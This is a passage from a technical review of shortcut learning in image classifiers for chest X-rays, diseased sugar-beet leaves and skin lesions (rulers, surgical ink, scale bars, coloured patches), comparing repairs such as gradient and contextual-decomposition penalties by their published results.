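The adversary raised the external score by 0.036 and lowered the internal one by 0.044. A developer who looked only at the internal test would have rejected the repair. Two of the other methods made the network worse on both tests. Matching the pneumonia rates meant deleting 77,117 images, or 35% of the training data, which probably explains much of the loss.

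*Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification* (Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a related penalty for COVID-19 models trained on pooled sources. But Janizek warns in the Allen School article that existing techniques don't work when source and disease coincide perfectly. In that case, a network that discarded information about an image's source would also have to discard information about the diagnosis.

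The alternative is to collect better data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared two COVID-19 networks trained on datasets of similar size. One dataset was COVIDx, a public collection released by the team behind COVID-Net. The other contained images from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months.

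| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC (three datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The better data improved the external AUC by 0.17 to 0.18, several times as much as the adversary did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repair, because the two datasets also contain different patients. Still, the network with the perfect internal score was close to useless on external data, and nobody needed to inspect its internals to choose the better network.

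### Cropping out everything but the lungs

Removing everything outside the lungs, to keep networks from relying on markers and borders, has had disappointing results. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) describes a system by Bassi and Attux that isolates the lungs before classifying them. Its heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but its results still showed signs of dataset bias.

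Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because contrast and sharpness vary with the X-ray machine and its software, and affect the lungs as much as the corners. To test for this, the researchers took radiographs of healthy patients, altered the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the two halves apart. Although these networks had not been trained to recognize disease, they separated COVID-19 patients from the others on COVIDx with an AUC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. On three other COVID-19 datasets they scored between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. A developer could run this check before training a diagnostic model, but only for a cue that somebody has thought of.

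Viviano and colleagues tested masking more directly, along with several subtler repairs that use the masks. In one task, networks had to detect enlarged hearts. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from a Spanish hospital and 90% of the healthy ones came from NIH. This link was reversed in the test images. The other task was the pneumonia task described above, in which disease was linked to X-ray direction. The table gives the AUC on the test images.

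| Training method | Hospital cue, reversed in test | Direction cue, reversed in test | No direction cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scramble pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Make activations match those for the scrambled image | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversary that compares full and scrambled images | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
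| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

(GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons both penalise a network for being sensitive to pixels outside the mask.)

Scrambling helped with the hospital cue, though its results varied a lot between training runs. Drawing sick and healthy patients equally from both hospitals gave an AUC of 0.93 on a test set balanced in the same way. For the direction cue, the best repair raised the network's score from 0.20 to 0.68, but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.60 when there was no cue to remove. Applying it as a precaution could therefore make a sound model worse. All these tests used hospitals or X-ray directions that the networks had seen in training, so they give little evidence of how well the repairs would work at a new hospital.

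The study also compared each network's attribution maps with the masks. Closer agreement didn't reliably go with better performance. For the direction cue, GradMask's maps agreed best with the masks, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. The repair that reached an AUC of 0.68 produced maps that agreed slightly less with the masks than the unrepaired network's did.

### Training networks to look at the lungs

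That result matters for repairs that use attribution maps during training. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) train a network so that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns less importance to the background. They report that the network outperformed several other methods at detecting COVID-19 in radiographs from outside sources.

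Two papers from 2026 have weaker evidence. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues train a classifier to produce heatmaps that a second network can't distinguish from outlines of the lungs. With one common network design, the share of the heatmap outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%, and the F1 score rose from 0.898 to 0.926. The same group's *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* instead penalises the classifier when more of the heatmap lies outside the lungs than inside, and when it depends too heavily on any one of texture, shape or brightness. The F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

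Both papers used a single public collection and had no external test, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The higher scores are therefore poor evidence that the classifiers stopped using a shortcut. Removing a shortcut would more likely lower the score on images from the same collection, as it did in the work by Janizek and colleagues.

The researchers' data preparation may also have inflated the scores. They enlarged the smaller classes with flipped, rotated, brightened and blurred copies before dividing the images into training and test halves. For viral pneumonia, they turned 1,345 radiographs into 5,000. Unless they kept each radiograph and its copies in the same half, the classifiers were tested partly on altered versions of their training images.

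## Background cues in images of diseased plants

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) was an earlier attempt to train networks to look at the right part of an image. The researchers trained networks to recognise a fungal disease of sugar beet, found that they relied on the gel under the leaves, and retrained them to ignore it. Nobody had added the gel to test the networks for shortcuts. The researchers also tested the repaired network on images without the gel.

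### Leaf discs on agar

Cercospora leaf spot is the most destructive leaf disease of sugar beet. The researchers sprayed plants with spores of the fungus and cut 2 cm-wide discs from the leaves 9, 14 or 19 days later. They laid the discs on agar, a nutrient gel, and photographed each one daily for five days, along with discs from untreated plants. This produced 1,906 images of inoculated discs and 504 of healthy ones. Only about half of the inoculated samples had visible spots. The researchers put all images of a given disc in the same set, either training or test, so a network couldn't score well by recognising individual discs.

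The hyperspectral camera measured many narrow bands of light, from 380 nanometres to 1,010 nanometres in the infrared, instead of just red, green and blue. The researchers trained one network on these images and another on colour (RGB) images made from three of the bands. The hyperspectral network had a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased discs, of 99%, and the RGB network had 89%. A network that always predicted "diseased" would get 50%.

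The researchers found 99% "slightly suspicious" for such a difficult task, so they made attribution maps with Grad-CAM. This method uses a network's last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, sums the weighted grids and keeps the positive values. The researchers then grouped the maps with a version of spectral relevance analysis.

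The hyperspectral network's maps covered the leaf for healthy discs but highlighted the agar for inoculated ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The RGB network used the spots when they were visible, but often used the agar when there were none.

The researchers also measured the light reflected by the agar and found that it differed between healthy and inoculated discs. The paper doesn't explain why. If the fungus altered the gel, the difference was a sign of infection, but it would be useless for diagnosing plants in a field, where there is no agar.

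In this case, the researchers searched for a cue because the score was so high, and they used the maps to locate it. Apart from the high score, an ordinary test would have given them no reason to worry.

### A penalty for the wrong reasons

A plant biologist looked at the maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The paper presents this as an interaction between expert and network, but the researchers simulated most of it by turning that one decision into a mask for every image, marking everything except the leaf.

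The repair uses these masks in a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small. It comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*:

L = −Σₙₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual prediction error. Here yₙₖ is 1 if image n belongs to class k and 0 if not, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to that class. The term is close to zero when the network is confident and right.

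The second term is the penalty. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert marked pixel j of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked pixels add nothing to this term. The derivative measures how much the sum of the log-probabilities over the classes would change if that pixel, xₙⱼ, changed slightly. Squaring it penalizes sensitivity in either direction.

The third term is a standard one that keeps the network's weights, θᵢ, small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

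Ross and colleagues penalised gradients in wrong regions instead of rewarding them in right ones because nobody knows how large the gradient in a right region should be. It can correctly be tiny when the network already predicts the answer with high confidence.

λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, and here that data also contains the cue. Ross and colleagues recommend setting it so that the first two terms are roughly equal in size, and found that an error of a factor of ten did little harm. Schramowski and colleagues instead judged by eye which value gave acceptable maps, and settled on 20 for the hyperspectral network. The clean maps they report are therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

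They also changed the penalty to use gradients at the last convolutional layer, to match Grad-CAM, and weighted the classes to compensate for the shortage of healthy discs.

### How the penalty moves weight

Suppose a model has two inputs, a signal s (spots on the leaf) and a cue c (the colour of the agar). Every diseased image has s = 1 and c = 2, and every healthy one has s = −1 and c = −2. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get z, and predicts disease with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The expert marks the cue as irrelevant. With two classes, the derivative in the penalty is (1 − 2p) times the cue weight.

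The table shows how the model changes during the repair, with λ₁ = 1 and the third term left out. Error and penalty are per image. The last column gives the predicted probability of disease for a diseased leaf on "healthy" agar (s = 1, c = −2).

| Stage | Signal weight | Cue weight | Error | Penalty | Diseased leaf, "healthy" agar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.049 | 1.180 | 0.14 |
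| Cue weight cut | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.313 | 0.009 | 0.55 |
| Signal weight raised | 3.0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.95 |

The models in the top and bottom rows fit the training images equally well, so their error terms are the same. Without the penalty, the top model would have the lower total loss, because its smaller weights make the third term smaller. With the penalty, the total loss is 1.23 for the top model and 0.049 for the bottom one. Cutting the cue weight lowers the penalty but raises the error, and raising the signal weight reduces the error again without adding to the penalty. In real training these changes happen together.

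Ross and colleagues tested the method on cues they had added themselves. In one test, they put a grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network scored 96% without the squares and 55% with them, and the penalty brought it back to about its original accuracy.

### Accuracy with and without the agar

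The leaf researchers had no test images free of the cue, so they made some by painting a uniform background over the agar. They tried two fills calculated from the training images: the average of the background and the average of the whole image, leaf included. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Background in test images | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral | Original agar | 99 | 95 |
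| Hyperspectral | Average background | 81 | 87 |
| Hyperspectral | Average whole image | 50 | 82 |
| RGB | Original agar | 89 | 87 |

The repair lowered accuracy on the original images because the agar under the leaf discs gave the same clues to the correct label as it had in the training images. The agar probably helped most with inoculated discs that had no visible spots, and the repaired network had to classify those by the leaf.

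The painted backgrounds also confirm that the unrepaired network relied on the agar, since it did much worse without the original agar. *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, doesn't include these results. The only gain it shows is better-looking maps, alongside a loss of four points.

The repair gained 6 points when the fill was an average of real backgrounds, and 32 when the average included leaf. The smaller figure is more believable because the first fill looks something like agar, while the second is unlike any background the network had seen, and that alone may have reduced the unrepaired network to guessing.

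The results also conflict with the maps in two ways. The unrepaired network's maps for inoculated discs had highlighted the agar, but it still scored 81% when every image had the same background, so it could tell many diseased leaves from healthy ones. The repaired network lost 8 to 13 points when only the background changed, even though its maps lay entirely on the leaf, so it still depended on the background, though less than before.

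The researchers measured an improvement only on edited pictures of the same kind of laboratory discs, so any benefit on leaves in a field has to be inferred.

The repair failed on the RGB network. The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background completely. They point out that the repaired hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the RGB range. In terms of the two-input example, the RGB images had too little signal for the weight to move to.

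They also tried the penalty on the copyright tag in the PASCAL horse photographs, this time with a neural network that had learned to use the tag. They trained the network on five classes and marked the tag's location as irrelevant. The network's maps stopped highlighting the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Only about a fifth of horse photographs carry the tag. If horses were about a fifth of the test set, tagged photographs made up only about 4% of it, so losing the tag can't explain the whole drop. The paper reports no test on horses without the tag, so it doesn't show whether the repair helped the network recognize them.

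### Explanations and trust

Schramowski and colleagues also ran an online study of whether explanations affect trust. They showed 106 people 30 tiny black-and-white images, each with the correct label and a supposed AI system's answer. The rule was that both top corners had to be white. The system's accuracy rose from 50% to 70% and then to 100% in every group of participants.

One group saw no explanations. A second group saw red dots on the two pixels that supposedly mattered most, and the dots soon settled on the correct corners. A third group saw dots that settled on the wrong pixels.

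People who saw wrong explanations trusted the system significantly less than people who saw correct explanations or none, and their trust didn't rise significantly even as its answers became perfect. The other two groups didn't differ significantly in overall trust. The participants couldn't correct the system, so the study doesn't test the paper's larger suggestion that correcting a model builds trust in it. The results do suggest that people will judge a model by its explanations even when its answers are right, which is a problem if a repair can improve the explanations without improving the model.

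### The cost of masks

The masks took little work to make here because a single rule covered every image. When the cue's position or shape varies between images, someone may have to mark it in each one, which *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) calls "laborious and non-trivial".

A developer may not need to mark every image. In a toy task with two valid rules, Ross and colleagues made a network switch rules by marking about 5% of the training images. When every training batch included marked images, marking 50 images in total, or 0.2% of the training set, was enough.

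They also proposed a version without masks, which trains a network, marks the inputs it is most sensitive to, and trains another network to avoid relying on those inputs. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already recovered the lost accuracy. But a person still has to decide which network relies on the most sensible inputs, and after too many rounds some networks went back to using the squares.

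Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, automate the marking in a different way. Their method finds the regions whose removal shifts the model's prediction towards another class, blurs or fills them in, and trains on the altered image with its original label. They report that this raised the accuracy of a CLIP model by 5.7% on ImageNet and by 18.0% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. But the method doesn't distinguish spurious cues from real evidence, so it may hide a swan's head as readily as the water. If it hides the head, the network learns to use the neck and wings too, which can make it more robust without removing any particular shortcut.

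### Cues that lie on the leaf

A mask can't exclude a cue that also affects the object, such as contrast in chest radiographs. If the lighting had differed between the healthy and inoculated discs, for example, the network could still have used that difference on the leaf despite the penalty. Viviano and colleagues suggest that some failures aren't tied to any location in the image, which may be why the same penalty barely helped in their test with X-ray direction.

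They also ran a simpler experiment in which the cue did have a location. Networks had to tell images with one cross from images with two, while a box in a bottom corner indicated the right answer in training and the wrong one in the test. An ordinary network got every test image wrong. Networks learned the task when everything around the crosses was scrambled during training, but their maps still highlighted the box. With the gradient penalty, the maps no longer highlighted the box and the network stopped relying on it, but training was unstable and never reached the best scores.

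### When the map improves more than the network

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six repairs of this kind, including one that penalises contextual decomposition scores instead of gradients. One test used pictures of clothing with a grey square in a corner, which revealed the label in the training images but not in the test images. A network trained without the squares scored 89.1%. The table shows, in per cent, the test accuracy for four of the repairs and how strongly three kinds of attribution map highlighted the square.

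| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.3 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 89.4 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 78.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| Reward for using the right region | 58.2 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
| Altered copies of the images | 87.7 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

The Grad-CAM penalty, the kind used on the leaves, gave the cleanest Grad-CAM maps but recovered only about two thirds of the lost accuracy, possibly because each unit in the last convolutional layer responds to a wide area of the image. A unit centred on the leaf can still respond to the agar beside it, and the penalty doesn't apply to that unit. Rewarding the right region made the Grad-CAM maps look somewhat better but didn't improve accuracy.

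The two-input example has a similar loophole. Dividing both original weights by ten reduces the penalty from 1.18 to 0.0003, because the penalty shrinks as the model becomes less confident. The model still gives the same answers and still relies on the agar.

The repair in the last row of the table, which Schramowski and colleagues also tested, adds copies of the training images with the cue randomized and the label unchanged. It did almost as well as the best penalty and needs no access to gradients, since the explanations can come from LIME. In their own test on clothing pictures, three altered copies of each image raised accuracy from 48% to 85%, the same as the penalty on input gradients. They didn't try it on the leaves, where the obvious version would have been training on discs with randomly swapped backgrounds.

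*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* develops this idea. A network can have a flat gradient at a training image and still react to a larger change in the background. One method searches for the most harmful change to the marked region and trains the network on the changed image. Another calculates limits on how far any such change could move the output and uses those limits in training. Across four datasets, both methods did better than all the earlier approaches tested, and combining them with a gradient-based penalty worked best. The search adds a lot of computation to training, and the limits are hard to apply to large networks.

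## Rulers, ink and coloured patches in skin-lesion images

The agar in the sugar-beet images always surrounded the leaf, so a single rule was enough to mark it. Photographs of skin lesions also contain things that aren't skin, such as rulers, pen marks and coloured patches, but their shape and position vary from picture to picture. Rulers are the most famous of these cues, but the popular story about them goes well beyond the original report. In that story, a classifier that rivalled dermatologists turned out to rely on rulers, and researchers discovered this by examining the model.

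### The source of the ruler story

Stanford University researchers trained the classifier, a neural network, on about 129,000 images of skin disease and published the results in *Nature* in 2017. It performed about as well as 21 dermatologists at judging whether lesions were malignant.

In *AI and the ruler*, a post on the blog Weird Universe, Alex (2023) traced the story to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page commentary on two letters to a dermatology journal. Its co-authors include Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist who worked on the Stanford classifier. The commentary discusses rulers in a few sentences, as an example of what can go wrong when photographs aren't standardised. Narla and colleagues write that the algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant", and that images with rulers were more likely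 to be malignant in their dataset.

The passage gives no figure for either tendency, doesn't explain how the team noticed the problem, and doesn't mention a repair. According to a retelling that Alex quotes, saliency methods exposed the ruler, and it was "the single most influential thing" the model looked for. Neither claim appears in the passage.

Novoa had told the story before the commentary came out. A 2017 Daily Beast article explained that dermatologists tend to use a ruler only when a lesion worries them, because they want to record its size. It described the bias as something developers still had to remove. Novoa also cites the bias in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* as a reason people will need to supervise such systems "for a long time".

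### Did the classifier use the ruler?

The published observation doesn't establish whether the classifier relied on rulers, because a perfect classifier would also call more of the ruler images malignant. If 60 of 100 images with rulers show cancer, compared with 20 of 100 without, a classifier that didn't use the rulers and made no mistakes would label 60% of the first set malignant and 20% of the second.

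To show that the ruler itself matters, someone would have to compare the network's answers on benign lesions with and without rulers, or add a ruler to a photograph and see whether the answer changes. The Stanford researchers may have run such a test, but the commentary doesn't describe one. It's quite plausible that the network used rulers, since they are easy to detect and were linked to the label, but the evidence for this best-known example of a medical shortcut is a remark with no published measurement to support it.

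A ruler, unlike a copyright tag, is real evidence about the lesion because it reflects a dermatologist's suspicion, much as a chest tube in an X-ray is evidence of a collapsed lung. Doctors at another hospital probably measure worrying lesions too, so a network that relied on rulers might pass an external test.

Relying on rulers would be a problem when nobody with medical training had looked at the lesion first. Dermatology Times mentions a possible phone app for people to check their own skin. A cautious user might put a ruler beside every mole and get a series of false alarms. Another might photograph a melanoma without a ruler, and the network would lack a cue it had learned to use.

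Narla and colleagues recommend training on more varied photographs, including ones with pen marks and rulers. That would weaken the shortcut only if the rulers in those photographs appeared beside benign lesions about as often as beside malignant ones.

### Surgical ink and a marketed classifier

The evidence for ink is much better. Doctors often outline or label a lesion with a violet skin marker before surgery. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affected a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, close-up photographs taken through a magnifying instrument.

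The researchers used 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas). They photographed each lesion before and after marking the skin with ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures by hand to make a third set. Because all three sets showed the same lesions, a difference in difficulty between marked and unmarked lesions can't explain the results. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

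| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 15.9% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 54.2% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 2.8% | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, each of which could lead to an unnecessary operation in a clinic. The network also detected one more melanoma, but that change is too small to be meaningful.

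The AUC hardly reflects this damage. It depends only on how the network ranks lesions, and the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas. If the ink had added the same amount to every score, the AUC wouldn't have changed, even if every mole had crossed the threshold for "melanoma". A buyer who compared products by AUC could miss a serious fault.

The cropped pictures produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the original unmarked ones, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. Something else around the lesions may also have misled the network, or the network may have worked better when the lesion filled more of the frame. Ink beside a mole is easier to crop out than the cues in chest X-rays, many of which affect the lungs themselves.

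This was mainly a test of inputs and outputs, which anyone with access to the product could have run. The researchers already suspected ink before the test. They also made heatmaps from the network's gradients, which pointed to the blue markings as a source of the false alarms, but comparing the same lesions with and without ink had already established the effect.

The cause of the fault is less certain. The study raises the possibility that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, which would make this a learned shortcut like the ruler. Ink could also have increased the scores because it is dark, irregular and blue, even if it was not linked to melanoma in the training data.

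### Adding scale bars to the same lesions

A follow-up by Winkler, Sies and colleagues came close to running the experiment that the ruler story lacked. Many dermoscopes print a scale bar on the image, which serves as a ruler. The researchers took pictures of 107 moles and 23 melanomas and digitally added scale bars in the styles of different manufacturers, making six altered sets and one without bars. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro on all 910 images. It is an approved product from the German company FotoFinder, and its network had trained on more than 150,000 images.

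Without a bar, the network flagged 13 of the 107 moles. With each of four of the six bars, it flagged between 60 and all 107. The number of melanomas it detected didn't change significantly.

For two of the bars, the AUC also fell significantly, to 0.848 and 0.520. An AUC of 0.520 is close to guessing, so with that bar the network could barely rank melanomas above moles. At least two other bars caused many more false alarms without significantly lowering the AUC, again because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

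Two of the six scale bars didn't significantly increase false alarms. This suggests that something about particular bars caused the problem, rather than any change to the picture. A developer who tested only one manufacturer's bar could easily have concluded that scale bars were harmless.

### Coloured patches on benign lesions

Most research on repairing skin-lesion classifiers uses public images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half of the benign lesions in a popular ISIC dataset have a brightly coloured patch next to them, often described as a band-aid, while none of the malignant ones do. This cue is potentially more dangerous than ink because a network that associates patches with benign lesions could miss a cancer with a patch beside it, whereas one that associates ink with cancer will raise false alarms.

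Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried to train a network to ignore the coloured patches. They used 21,654 images whose diagnosis was certain, 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. The patches are obvious to anyone who looks through the images, so finding the cue didn't require inspecting the model's internals.

The study's evidence that an ordinary network used the patches is a set of Grad-CAM heatmaps in which the patches are bright. As the cat and dog experiment showed, such heatmaps are weak evidence by themselves. The study doesn't report pasting patches onto other lesions or removing them from the same photographs.

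### The contextual decomposition penalty

Like the gradient penalty used on the sugar-beet network, this repair adds a second term to the quantity that training tries to make small. The difference lies in how it measures reliance on the marked pixels. *Contextual decomposition* splits the score that a network gives to a class into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

Here g(x) is the score for image x, before the network converts it to a probability. The first part, β(x), is the contribution from a chosen group of pixels, such as those in a patch. The second part, γ(x), is everything else, including effects that depend on the patch and the rest of the image together.

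The method passes the two parts through the network one layer at a time. At a unit that replaces negative totals with zero, β becomes what the unit would output given only the patch's contribution, and γ becomes the rest of the actual output.

For example, a tiny network might compute a score for "benign" by adding the outputs of two units.

| Unit | From the patch | From the lesion | Output | β (patch) | γ (the rest) |
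|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Score for "benign"** | | | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Unit A would output 3 if it received only the patch's contribution, so its β is 3. Its real output is 2, which leaves −1 for γ. Over the whole network, the patch accounts for 3 of the 6 points in favour of "benign".

Training then minimises

L = −Σᵢ Σ_c yᵢ,c log f(xᵢ)_c + λ Σᵢ Σ_S |β(xᵢ,S) − tᵢ,S|

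The first term is the usual prediction error, summed over images i and classes c. In the second, S is a group of pixels that someone has marked, t is the contribution they think it should make, and the constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a patch, t is zero, so the penalty in the example would be 3λ. A developer can also set t above zero to make a network rely more on the marked pixels.

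The gradient penalty measures how much the network's output would change if the marked pixels changed slightly. Contextual decomposition estimates the pixels' total contribution to the output, so in principle it can detect a network that barely reacts to a small change in the patch but relies heavily on its presence.

Using contextual decomposition also takes fewer computing resources than penalising gradients. Penalising a gradient means computing the gradient of a gradient during training, which Rieger and colleagues say more than doubles the memory needed even in the simplest case. Contextual decomposition is computed during the network's ordinary forward pass. Developers can also leave the early layers fixed and retrain only the last ones, as the researchers did with a network already trained on ImageNet.

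The repair still requires marking the patches, so the researchers wrote a program that divided each picture into regions of similar colour and picked out those whose average colour was far from a typical white person's skin tone. They had the impression that the repair worked less well on patches closer to that tone. The same rule might mark healthy skin as a patch in photographs of people with darker skin, so a developer would have to change it before using it more widely.

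### What the penalty gained

The researchers tested each network on all the test images and on only those without patches. The first three columns of the table come from their results, averaged over three training runs. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

| Training | F1, no patches | AUC, no patches | AUC, all images | Implied AUC, patched benign vs malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
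| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On images without patches, the contextual decomposition penalty raised the AUC by 0.02 and the F1 score by 0.05. Its advantage over simply leaving the patched images out of the training data was only 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. This small advantage may be real, since standard deviations between runs were below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1.

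Leaving out the patched images removed roughly 45% of the dataset but did no visible harm, whereas deleting 35% of the training images made the network worse in the pneumonia study by Janizek and colleagues. The smaller skin-lesion dataset probably sufficed because the discarded images were all benign, and benign images still outnumbered malignant ones by more than four to one, down from more than eight to one.

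The gradient penalty did badly, and Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalising gradients hinders learning useful features. Their test is weak evidence for this, because memory limits forced them to train this version on only 16 images at a time with a very low learning rate, and they couldn't search widely for better settings. On an easier task in the same paper, the gradient penalty did slightly better than their own method.

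### What the patch test leaves out

All the networks scored higher when the test included patched images, which looks like a sign that they were using the patches. The last column of the table helps to check this. About half of the benign images have patches and no malignant image does, so the overall AUC should be roughly the average of two others:

AUC (all) ≈ ½ × AUC (no patches) + ½ × AUC (patched benign vs malignant)

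For the ordinary network, 0.93 is halfway between 0.87 and 0.99. The estimates could be off by 0.01 or 0.02 because the published figures are rounded. They also assume that patches are as common in the test images as in the whole dataset.

The network in the second row was trained without any patched images, so it couldn't have learned that patches mean "benign", yet it still separated patched moles from cancers almost perfectly. Perhaps those moles were easier to recognise as harmless, or the photographs differed in some other way. An unfamiliar patch might also happen to lower a network's score for cancer. The equally high scores of the ordinary and repaired networks on patched images therefore don't show whether the ordinary network relied on the patches or whether the repair ended that reliance.

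Neither version of the test includes the most important case, a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, because the dataset has no such images. Researchers could create some by pasting patches onto photographs of cancers, as the scale-bar study did with scale bars, and then count how many cancers each network missed. On that test, a repair might be far more valuable than its 0.02 gain in AUC suggests, or it might have changed little besides the heatmaps.

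### Planted cues in digits and film reviews

Rieger and colleagues also tried the penalty on cues that they had planted, which let them build test sets where the cue no longer helped. In one experiment, they gave each handwritten digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. Another experiment used grey squares, much like the test by Ross and colleagues. In a third, they planted words in film reviews that a network had to classify as positive or negative. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

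| Planted cue | Chance | No repair | Contextual decomposition penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the digit | 10 | 0.2 | 31.0 | 0.2 |
| Grey square beside the digit | 10 | 60.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| "text" or "video" added to the review | 50 | 56.6 | 75.4 | – |
| "the" or "a" | 50 | 57.8 | 68.2 | – |
| "he" or "she" | 50 | 64.2 | 78.0 | – |

The gains are many times larger than on skin lesions. Some of these networks depended almost entirely on the planted cue, and every test example had that cue removed or reversed.

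The coloured digits are the hardest case because the colour cue is on the digit itself, so no mask can separate the two. The researchers instead penalised what single pixels contributed in isolation. A single pixel can show colour but not shape, so the network had to rely more on groups of pixels. Accuracy rose from almost nothing to 31%, which is well above chance but far below what a network achieves on ordinary digits. A colour cast over a whole skin photograph would pose a similar problem.

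### Removing patches from a network's activations

Anders and colleagues also worked on the coloured patches, using the 2019 edition of the ISIC data. They argue against both of the simpler repairs, because deleting the affected images also discards useful information and retraining a large model from scratch can be expensive. The ISIC result for the network trained without patched images suggests that the loss of information can be negligible when the affected class has enough other images.

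Their objection to penalties is more serious. Other researchers have shown that they can change a network's attribution maps almost at will without changing its predictions. A network could therefore learn to satisfy a penalty on its explanations while still relying on the cue.

They instead applied the projective form of Class Artifact Compensation, which removes a concept direction from the network's activations, and report that it made a skin-lesion classifier more robust. Band-aids vary in appearance, so researchers can't paste one standard version onto test photographs, and measuring the effect raises the same circularity problem as it did for the mannequin head.

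The researchers' trial with coloured digits gives some support for the method. When they coloured every test digit, projection improved accuracy if they used a direction calculated from coloured and uncoloured examples, but a random direction reduced accuracy to well below that of the unrepaired network. The benefit therefore depended on which direction they removed.

In the same setting, the augmentative form of the repair, which retrains the network, did even better. Some unrepaired networks' accuracy dropped from about 99% to about 10% when all the digits were coloured. After the repair, every network scored almost as well on the coloured digits as on the normal test.

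A cue that varies in appearance is harder to remove. In ImageNet photographs of ocarinas, a kind of flute, the cue was a colourful pattern that differed between pictures. After the repair, heatmaps showed that the network still relied on parts of the pattern. Anders and colleagues suggest that one direction may not have captured all the variations, or that their example images didn't define the pattern precisely enough. Patches on skin differ in colour, shape and position, so a network could also still partly rely on them after a repair.

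### Changing the photograph instead of the model

For the two marketed classifiers, the published advice was to change the images. Winkler, Fink and colleagues recommend avoiding skin markings in images meant for a neural network. Winkler and colleagues give the same advice about scale bars, "unless specific measures counteracting effects are implemented", a condition the manufacturer could meet by repairing the network.

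Keeping ink out of photographs is easy, and it works immediately for products already in use. But it relies on every clinic knowing and following the rule, including clinics whose dermoscopes print a scale bar on each image by default. It also does nothing about cues that nobody has tested. A manufacturer could test for the known cues by running both experiments on each new version, with ink and with every common type of scale bar, and reporting the false alarms at the threshold doctors use.

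## Gender cues in an occupation classifier built on a language model

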